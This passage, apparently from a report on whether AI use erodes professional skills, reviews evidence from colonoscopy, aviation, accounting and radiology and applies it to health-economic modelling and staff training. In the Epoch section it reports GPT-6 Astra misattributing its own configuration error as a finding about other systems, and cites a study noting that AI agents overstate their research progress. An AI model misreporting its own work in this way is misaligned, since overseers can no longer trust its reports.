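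In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The Polish results partly support this, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, as before. However, advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable fall in their detection, and nothing else measurably improved.

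In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for better trials. Their paper had suggested randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without the software in random order.

### Attempts to repeat the Polish result

Two larger studies have found no lasting decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors (53, according to the journal's 2026 author commentary) at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed the software in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with the software to 2,356 similar ones without it. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

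*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, describes this as reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners. Doctors may also improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss. The editorial contrasts the result with the fall in the Polish study, which it says occurred mainly among less experienced doctors. That cannot be right, because every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

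*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed despite the matching. If the letter is right, though, a steady adenoma detection rate could hide a decline in finding the large adenomas and cancers that matter most.

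The second study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away altogether. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

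| Group | Unaided, before | With the software | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept little of their gain. Their average rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, but several doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for who had done the examinations, the difference between the two phases almost vanished.

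The change was tiny for the experienced doctors, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so a drop nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been averse to using it, and a doctor who mostly ignores the software has little opportunity to become dependent on it.

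Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the decline may be real but temporary. This is a reasonable explanation for the Norwegian result but not for the Japanese one, because the doctors in Japan also worked without the software during a period when their colleagues, and probably they themselves, were using it in other rooms.

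*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Two larger studies suggest otherwise, so experienced doctors seem more likely than not to keep most of their ability to spot growths. It is less certain whether they use that ability on days without the software.

### Pilots who can fly but lose their place

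Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, for about five hours in a simulator. The researchers turned off different parts of the automation and counted the errors that would have mattered in a real flight.

The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but largely intact. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) turned off, yet the group made few serious errors.

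The 16 pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All of them had learned the older method, which relies on radio stations and paper charts, but none had practised it recently.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tune in to a radio station | 1 of 16 |
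| Fly to the station | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious navigation error. The first two rows suggest that the pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but Casner and colleagues think they had lost the habit of checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next.

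The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and the remaining five all strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

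Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this to mean that pilots can keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. That may be right, but the study had only 16 pilots, and people who are easily distracted might make more errors whatever they do in the cockpit.

The study also lacked a baseline test from before the pilots' years with automation and a comparison group that had flown without it. Casner and colleagues inferred the decay from the pilots' good initial training and their poor performance later. The pilots might always have been better at handling the aircraft than at navigating it. The 1971 study makes that less likely, because pilots tested before and after a break showed the same split.

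In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual flying skills.

### Accountants who lost their software

Accounting is closer to modelling, because an accountant's work consists of calculations and judgements about what they mean. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm whose software had carried out one accounting process largely by itself for years. When the firm switched to a less automated program, the accountants found they could no longer do the process without the old software.

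*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), which the same team published five years earlier, appears to describe the same case. The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. A firm that buys a machine for £50,000 and expects to use it for ten years might charge £5,000 a year against its profits. Software can do this for thousands of assets, so an accountant may not have to think about the rule until someone sells a machine in year four and asks what it was worth in the books. One accountant told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

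Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. The software was reliable, so the accountants and their managers became complacent. The accountants then paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to keep up their own knowledge and checked results less carefully. Their understanding declined, which made them more dependent on the software.

Workers and managers may not notice the loss of skill while the software is running, as Macnamara and colleagues' argument predicts, because the accounts are still correct and nobody asks the accountants to produce them without it. Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University likewise says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

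This is a case study of one firm, and the researchers did not test the accountants before and after. Changing software is disruptive even for people who know their work well. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) says the accountants had used the automated system for more than a decade, so some may have joined after the firm adopted it and never learned the process. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' definition of skill erosion covers both people who forgot and people who never learned, so we can't tell from this case how much of the loss was due to forgetting.

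*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial, but believed that complacency had caught his team off guard. He could be right about both, since ten years of saved time may well be worth a few difficult months.

### Experienced programmers and modellers

Little of the evidence about programmers measures the loss of skills they already had. According to the introduction to the Scientific American article, reliance on AI degrades software engineers' abilities, but the only programming study the article describes is Shen and Tamkin's trial, which tested how well people learned something new.

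Awan followed experienced developers over time, but recorded what they did at work rather than what they could do without AI. Communications of the ACM reports a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers said that generative AI made their tasks feel easier. The researchers concluded that people were handing problem-solving to the AI and concentrating on gathering and combining the answers. One would expect skill loss to begin this way, but how easy people say their tasks feel does not show whether they could still solve the problems themselves.

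None of this work measures skill decay among experienced programmers or modellers. To measure it, researchers would have to test the same people unaided before they began using an AI system and again a year or two later, and compare them with similar people who had not used one.

That would be harder than in colonoscopy. The Polish doctors performed 1,443 unaided examinations in about six months, and the researchers could count the result of each one. A health economist may build only a few models a year, and there are no known correct answers to check them against. Suppose 20 modellers each took five test cases before and five after, and their success rate fell from 50% to 40%. With 100 results on each side, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so a real ten-point fall could easily be mistaken for chance. Comparing each modeller with her own earlier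 results would help somewhat, but she would remember any cases she had already taken.

### What professionals fear

In a US survey published in June 2026 and reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

British family doctors seem less worried about losing skills. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 of them in January 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*. When asked whether AI would reduce reliance on traditional skills over the next ten years, 41% said core skills would remain largely unchanged, 34% thought AI would change which skills matter most, 16% thought it would replace some core skills, and 9% were unsure.

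The two surveys used different questions, so they are not evidence that American doctors are more anxious. A British doctor could expect AI to replace some of her skills and welcome it, particularly for paperwork. Of the 915 respondents who gave a view, 89% expected AI to affect documentation and 48% diagnostic problem-solving. The respondents were also volunteers from a doctors' website who received a shopping voucher, so they may not be typical.

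The tasks doctors already hand to AI may matter more than what they expect. About half of the respondents used generative AI in their clinical work. Of these, 51% used it to write letters and 28% used it for differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor who stops writing letters loses little that she needs to treat patients. But a differential diagnosis is a consideration set, and a doctor who always gets it from an AI system may become slower to think of a condition the system leaves out.

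Whether professionals worry about losing skill is poor evidence of whether they are losing it. Most doctors have no measurement of how well they work unaided, and if people don't notice their own decline, the ones who worry may not be the ones losing skill. The US figures suggest that many professionals know about the risk in general, so a lack of warning is probably not the main problem.

### How far this applies to modelling

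We can infer little from the colonoscopy results about whether a modeller would forget how to choose a structure. Spotting an adenoma takes sustained attention to a moving picture, and a doctor has to do it in seconds, whereas a modeller has days to decide whether a drug's effect should end when patients stop taking it. If the Polish doctors did become less watchful, the closest parallel is an economist reviewing 1,500 lines of AI-written code, who may read less carefully once she is used to a system that flags most of the errors.

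The pilots are a better guide because they kept their manual skills but struggled with the thinking, and modelling involves almost no manual skill. Like the pilots with the faulty altimeter, a modeller might notice that an ICER looks strange and still fail to work out why. But the pilots' tasks had correct answers printed on a chart, and the pilots had to recall steps in order under time pressure. Nobody has shown that people lose general knowledge, such as the fact that drug effects often fade, as quickly as they forget a sequence of steps.

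Of the three groups, the accountants did the work most like a modeller's and had gone longest without practice. Their case makes it plausible that a team of modellers could lose its understanding over ten years without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence about how fast this would happen, or about skills that depend more on judgement than on rules.

How much skill professionals lose depends largely on which part of the work they hand over. Anthropic's figures suggest that programmers still make most of the planning decisions, so they continue to practise planning even if their coding gets rusty. This offers some protection, but partial practice can be less useful than it looks. Casner and colleagues thought that pilots who fly by hand while following the flight director probably don't keep their instrument scanning sharp, because the display already calculates what they should do. An economist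 who adjusts a model structure proposed by an AI system may be getting similarly limited practice.

A doctor needs to find adenomas unaided only when the software is off, which may be rare in most hospitals that have it, whereas a modeller who reviews AI-built models needs her own judgement every time, because a better alternative may be missing from the AI system's output. A small loss of skill could therefore do more harm in modelling than in colonoscopy, and it would be much harder to detect.

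## Whether human judgement still adds anything when the AI is stronger

Losing the skill to judge a model matters only if that judgement would have improved the result. An economist who reasons better than her AI system can catch some of its mistakes and poor choices. If the AI system reasons better than she does, her corrections may do more harm than good, and losing the skill may matter no more than losing long division did after the calculator. This objection to keeping human reasoning in charge is hard to answer, and it gets stronger as AI systems improve.

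### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose an AI system makes the right choice 80% of the time. A reviewer corrects 40% of its wrong choices but also overrules 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 choices, she fixes eight and spoils four, so 84 are right instead of 80. With a better AI system, the same reviewer would fix fewer wrong choices and spoil more right ones.

| Right choices by the AI system alone, out of 100 | Wrong choices fixed | Right choices spoiled | Right after review |
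|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 4 | 84 |
| 90 | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 5 | 94.4 |

If the AI system is right a share *a* of the time, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its wrong choices and wrongly changes a share *f* of its right ones, review helps only when (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*. For this reviewer, review stops helping once the AI system is right about 89% of the time.

These rates are invented, and a reviewer would probably turn fewer right choices into wrong ones by asking the AI system to reconsider than by overruling it. If deskilling from lack of practice halves the share of mistakes she corrects, her reviews do more harm than good once the AI system is right more than 80% of the time. A firm that let its modellers' skills fade could then be right to conclude that their reviews were no longer worth having.

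Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The losses were mostly in tasks where people had to decide between options, which is much of a reviewer's work.

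### What happened with calculators

Researchers have studied calculators in schools since the 1970s. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 research reports in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). In every grade except the fourth, using calculators alongside traditional teaching improved the average pupil's arithmetic on paper. In the fourth grade, when American pupils are nine or ten, sustained use seemed to harm basic skills.

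Later work is a little less favourable. Ellington pooled 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), and her 2003 article covers 54. Pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When pupils were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, although having used calculators did not hold them back. An early review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, found that calculators helped with computation but found little evidence that they improved understanding.

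Calculators mostly did not destroy pupils' arithmetic skills, but the pupils' teachers had kept teaching arithmetic by hand. The studies therefore support using a tool alongside practice, and provide little evidence about what happens when a tool replaces practice, as the ordinary chatbot did for many of the Turkish pupils.

Studies of schoolchildren cannot test the separate claim that adults no longer need long division. That claim is probably true, because calculators are almost never wrong and they leave the user to decide what to calculate. A modeller who enters 1/0.20 to get 5 has already decided to treat the death rate as constant. An AI system that builds the whole model makes that decision as well as doing the arithmetic.

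The comparison therefore works fairly well for coding. A health economist who can no longer write the formula for a half-cycle correction has lost little if her AI system gets it right nearly every time. The comparison works less well for conceptualisation, where she may never find out whether the AI system chose well.

### Bainbridge's reply

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for keeping up people's skills. She argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Typically, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

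At that moment he needs more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving unusually, but he has had less practice than an operator who runs the plant by hand. Unused knowledge becomes harder to recall, and Bainbridge thought that people develop this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing whether it works. Someone who takes over in an emergency also has to act on very little information about the plant's current state, whereas operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

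The first people to monitor an automated plant can do the job because they used to run the plant themselves. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Attendees at NICE's workshop had much the same worry about economists who have never built a model.

Monitoring is also hard because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a reviewer working through a long checklist could do the same.

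Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than he does. The company asks him to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, but if his judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear which of them he should reject.

She agreed with the objection that a weaker reasoner cannot reliably check a stronger one, but she still saw reason to invest in operators. She expected people to remain involved for reasons besides efficiency, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them, and those people would need to be able to do the job. The most successful automation may therefore require the most training, because operators who rarely have to step in get almost no practice from the work itself. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she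 thought it should use methods they can follow, even if others would be more efficient.

### When the AI can check its own work

The operators Bainbridge described were usually the last safeguard. An AI system can now check its own work or another system's, without the lapse in attention that affects people after half an hour. Bainbridge would probably have approved, since she wanted automatic alarms to do the routine monitoring, but she also asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working.

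NICE tested what automatic checking can do on an Excel model it had already built and checked, which compared two ways of managing asthma. Its partner Value Analytics Labs automated NICE's 14-item checklist. For each item, a program changed the model's inputs and recalculated the results, and OpenAI's o4-mini decided whether the new results made sense.

The AI system and the human check agreed that the model passed 12 items. Item 13, on adverse events, did not apply because the treatment had none. The AI system failed the model on item 5, which the human check had passed. That test sets quality of life to zero, which should leave no QALYs, but a person had forgotten to reset the values that vary with age and sex. The AI system was right about the results it had been given, and the model passed once someone had corrected the test.

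Agreement on 12 of 14 items is weak evidence that the AI system can find faults, because the model had already passed a human check. A tool that passed every item without reading the results would have agreed on all 13 items that applied. The disagreement is better evidence that the AI system was reading the results, and it did catch a mistake that a person had made. To find out how many faults such a tool misses, NICE would need to test it on models with known errors.

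The checklist covered only logic and arithmetic. NICE notes that modellers also use harder tests, such as swapping the inputs for the two treatments or changing the survival curves, which the exercise left out. A model that assumed a lifelong treatment effect could have passed the whole checklist. So an AI system can take over much of the monitoring Bainbridge thought people did badly, but this test is no evidence that it can spot a suboptimal suggestion.

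Bainbridge's point about time pressure is also weaker for modelling. A pilot has to keep the aircraft in the air while working out what is wrong, whereas an economist can usually spend another day on a strange ICER. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure, but the economist still has to know enough to use the extra day.

### What the strongest systems still do badly

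An AI system may handle an unusual disease better than its user does, so another of Bainbridge's assumptions, that the machine would leave people the hardest cases, need not hold for AI. Whether people can still contribute depends on what current AI systems do badly, which the research group Epoch AI has tested on its own staff's work.

In the October 2026 round, six AI systems attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each system received about as much context as a new employee would, then had one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The systems did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than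 at work that required judgement.

An AI's checks on its own work may not be enough, as a mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. In a pilot experiment on other AI systems, it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra had all the information it needed to find its error, but it reported the failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing.

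In November, Epoch tested six newer systems, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* In research tasks, the systems reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also relied on their first attempts, much as the chess players stopped looking once they saw the familiar checkmate. The systems preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a reviewer.

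Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a larger gap in original research. They asked AI agents to find a technique for training AI that would match the gains from a recent human invention the agents had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains. In their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye also warn about AI's own account of its progress.

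These gaps may not last. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1 the month before, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Hong and colleagues dropped one charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The tests were small, and Epoch's own staff set the standard. The AI systems also didn't get comments and another chance when a first draft fell short, as an employee would.

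Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors, "which makes it harder to describe" them. If he is right, checklists will become less useful for finding faults in an AI system's work, and reviewers will need more judgement to find them.

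### People relax when the AI is good

Even a reviewer who could improve on a strong AI system may not try. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications with advice from AI systems of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less time and effort and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI, and the difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

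This is a problem for the common compromise of buying the best AI system available and relying on a person to catch its mistakes. It does not refute the objection, because a company with an excellent AI system could stop asking recruiters to review the system's choices.

An experiment with 27 radiologists shows that experience still helps when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked them to classify 50 breast X-rays and gave them suggested classifications that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong.

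| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. A hospital whose AI system was nearly always right could therefore conclude from its ordinary results that experienced radiologists were no better than beginners. The value of their experience would show only in the rare cases where the system was wrong, and experienced radiologists gave the right answer in less than half of such cases.

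People may also think less critically when they trust the AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Lee suggests in *Communications of the ACM* that high confidence in AI could make people feel that a task takes less effort.

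The survey cannot show that trusting AI causes people to think less. People may trust it most on easy tasks that need little thought, and it makes sense to check a reliable system less often. But a modeller who has seen an AI system get fifty half-cycle corrections right has learned very little about whether it chooses good model structures. If her confidence in the corrections carries over to the structures, she will stop checking the structures, where she is most needed.

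The case for human judgement on grounds of accuracy depends on facts that are changing quickly. If AI systems come to choose structures better than economists do and can recognise their own poor choices, a human reviewer will add little accuracy and may reduce it. People might still want human reasoning for two other reasons, which depend less on who reasons better.

### Who answers for the model

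However good AI systems became, NICE could keep its rule that the submitting organisation is accountable for a model, but the rule does not by itself require anyone to understand the model. Companies are already accountable for products that no single employee fully understands, and a drug company could accept the consequences of an AI system's mistake in the same way.

Kevin Crowston, who helped write the definition of deskilling given earlier, told Communications of the ACM that people "must be able to account for their actions". He thinks some decisions, especially those that affect others, must stay with people, and that society should protect certain basic skills, such as verifying a calculation.

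Software engineers seem to feel this responsibility too. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied ten junior and ten senior engineers. Both groups stressed that they were responsible for their code, and worried about losing skills and not understanding what they had produced. The researchers suggest that juniors should record and justify their most important instructions to the AI system, while seniors make sure that they "remain authors of their reasoning". The proposal is based on interviews, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

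Bainbridge wrote that an operator who only monitors an automated process has a boring job with a great deal of responsibility, and no chance to gain or keep the skills he needs to handle it. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. An economist who signs off AI-built models that she could not defend would be in a similar position, although she might find it harder to switch the AI off.

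STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced experimental rules for 2027 that ask authors to show they understand their work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors can submit no more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

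The committee thus allows people to delegate the work as long as somebody can explain the result. A video is far from perfect evidence of that, since an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. A person who can explain a proof may also be unable to find one. The rules have not discouraged many people from submitting. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

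NICE could ask for something similar by having an economist explain, without an AI system, why a drug's effect should last for life, but the case for it would be somewhat different. Researchers go to a conference partly to understand new results, so a correct proof that nobody can explain gives them less than they came for. Patients mainly need NICE to make good decisions. If a committee could make better decisions with a model that no economist understood, insisting on an explanation would harm some patients.

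Accountability is still a good reason to insist on human judgement, because patients and companies can challenge NICE's decisions, and it is difficult to challenge an assumption that nobody can explain. An AI system could explain it, but the committee would then need someone who could tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds good. This raises the question of accuracy again, so the argument from accountability is only partly independent of it.

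### What a model should count

The remaining reason is that some modelling choices depend on what people value, so better reasoning alone cannot settle them. *Social, ethical, and other value judgments in health economics modelling* (2020) drew on interviews with 22 professionals in the field in British Columbia, Canada. It found that social and ethical values influenced early decisions about a model, its assumptions, the trade-offs between desirable features, and how much evidence modellers required.

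Discounting, which the two-state model has so far left out, is a clear example. Suppose the £30,000 is paid at the start and the value of future health falls by a constant percentage with each year of delay. Average discounted survival is then 1/(death rate + discount rate). At a discount rate of 3.5%, the treatment therefore adds 1/0.235 − 1/0.285, or about 0.75 QALYs.

| Annual discount rate | QALYs gained | ICER per QALY |
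|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | £30,000 |
| 1.5% | 0.88 | about £34,200 |
| 3.5% | 0.75 | about £40,200 |

Only the first two results fall within NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000. NICE normally uses 3.5% and allows 1.5% in some circumstances. An AI system could help with part of the choice, such as forecasting how much richer people will be in future. But a more accurate forecast would not answer the ethical question of how much a health service should favour people who are ill now over people who will be ill later.

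The same is true of how much evidence to require. Even if an AI system put the chance that a drug's effect lasts for life at 60%, and the estimate was sound, a committee would still have to decide whether it was worse to pay for a drug that stops working or to refuse one that keeps working.

This reason holds even if AI systems become far better than people at everything else in modelling. But it supports human control over only a small part of the work, and it gives modellers no special authority, because an economist's view of how to weigh future patients counts for no more than anyone else's. NICE sets the discount rate in its methods guidance, so the modeller does not normally choose it.

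She may have to notice the value judgements that no guidance covers. Leaving out the health of family carers, for example, is a decision about whose health counts, though it can look like a technical simplification. An AI system could probably list many such choices if asked, and might find more than she would. The committee would then have to make the choices itself, and its members would need to understand the model well enough to know what they were choosing.

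## Why firms and workers may let skills run down

A firm can value human judgement and still let it weaken. When an economist delegates a model to AI, her employer gets the finished work this week. Her lack of practice does no harm until somebody needs the skill, perhaps years later, when she works somewhere else. The loss then falls partly on her, partly on her next employer, and partly on a profession with fewer people who can check a model.

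### A small model of the incentive

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anybody making a mistake. Let *s* be a worker's skill, measured by what she produces in a year without AI, and let *a* be the share of her work that she delegates. Each year her skill changes by

λ(1 − *a*) − δ*s*

where λ is the rate at which she learns by doing the work and δ is the rate at which skill decays. Her output is *s* + *ga*, so *g* is the gain from delegating everything.

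Suppose λ and δ are both 0.1. If she never delegates, her skill and output both settle at 1, where learning and decay balance. If *g* is 0.3 and she starts to delegate everything, her output jumps to 1.3. It then falls as her skill decays, drops below 1 after about three and a half years, and ends up at 0.3. Her total output stays higher than if she had never delegated for about seven and a half years, so a manager who leaves before then will have a good record.

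Each extra unit of work delegated today brings a gain of *g* but reduces skill by λ. That loss shrinks over time at rate δ, because the skill would have decayed anyway. A decision-maker with discount rate *r* therefore values the loss at λ/(*r* + δ), and delegates when *g* is greater than this.

| Decision-maker | Discount rate *r* | Gain needed to justify delegating | Delegates when *g* is 0.3? |
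|---|---|---|---|
| Someone patient | 0.05 | 0.67 | No |
| A manager who expects high turnover | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |

Turnover raises the discount rate because a worker's skill is worth nothing to her employer once she leaves. If the manager discounts the future at 5% a year and staff leave at a rate of 35% a year, *r* is 0.40 and the average worker stays for just under three years. With these numbers, the employer gains from delegation whenever the average stay is shorter than about five and a half years.

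Over her career, the worker loses more (0.67) than the manager gains (0.3). She could offer to take lower pay in return for doing the work herself, but she may not be able to afford that. Her next employer would also have to recognise her skill to pay for it, and skill is hard to judge from finished work when everyone uses AI. If her current employer compares her output this year with that of colleagues who delegate, she has good reason to be as impatient as the manager.

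The model leaves out a lot. Better AI raises *g*, and once *g* passes 0.67 even the patient decision-maker delegates. Better AI may also make the old skill less valuable. The model assumes that delegated work teaches nothing, which was probably not true of the customer-support workers. It also omits new skills that replace old ones.

### How juniors used to pay for their training

Firms have always had a reason to neglect training, as Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. Gary Becker argued that a firm won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. Firms dealt with this problem by giving juniors work that earned the firm money while they learned. A law firm, for example, can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. AI can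 now do much of this work.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model how AI affects this bargain. They assume that a junior has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for it. The senior wants to prolong the training to get more work from her. AI takes over the simplest tasks, so a junior must learn more before she is useful. It may also increase how much she can produce once she is fully trained.

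The result depends on the ratio between what a fully trained person produces and what a novice produces when she knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. Below *e*, it may be less profitable. Training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained economist produces £100,000 of work a year. A trainee is unpaid, but she can leave at any time and earn what she produces. To keep her, the firm must teach her just fast enough for her output to grow at her discount rate, say 20% a year. If her output starts at £*x* a year, training lasts ln(100,000/*x*)/0.2 years. The firm discounts at the same rate, so growth and discounting cancel, and the present value of her work is £*x*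 times the number of years she trains.

A lower starting point makes the training longer but the trainee's work worse. The firm does best when *x* is £100,000/*e*, or about £36,800, and the training then lasts five years. AI makes no difference until it can produce more than £36,800 of work by itself. Beyond that, the firm has to bring the trainee up to AI's level before she is of any use.

| Output of AI alone | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the trainee's work to the firm |
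|---|---|---|---|---|
| £36,800 or less | £100,000 | 2.72 or more | 5 years | £184,000 |
| £60,000 | £100,000 | 1.67 | 2.6 years | £153,000 |
| £90,000 | £100,000 | 1.11 | 6 months | £47,000 |
| £90,000 | £300,000 | 3.33 | 5 years | £552,000 |

If supervising a trainee costs a total of £100,000, the firm stops training only in the third case. In the fourth, AI does junior work just as well, but it also triples what an expert can do, so training is more profitable than ever. Rayo describes these two effects as "a race between the two" in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

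Firms could restore the bargain by having juniors agree to work for lower pay after their training, or governments could offer grants and loans. Both options are expensive for somebody, according to Kellogg Insight. Rayo prefers that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above AI's level. In modelling, graduates would need to be able to question a model's structure when they start their first job.

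*The Capability Transfer* (2026) concludes that if AI does the routine work, a firm that wants to train its own senior staff must give hard cases to beginners and accept worse work in the meantime. Juniors used to start with routine work and move up to hard cases. Without the routine work, only the hard cases can still turn them into experts. In health economics, a junior would decide how long to assume a drug's effect lasts, while AI wrote the spreadsheet. A firm with a submission due next month would probably ask someone senior to make that decision.

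### Learning from a worse mentor

Juniors can lose out even if they all keep their jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025, revised June 2026) is a theory paper in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts each train several novices, so their methods spread and the economy grows.

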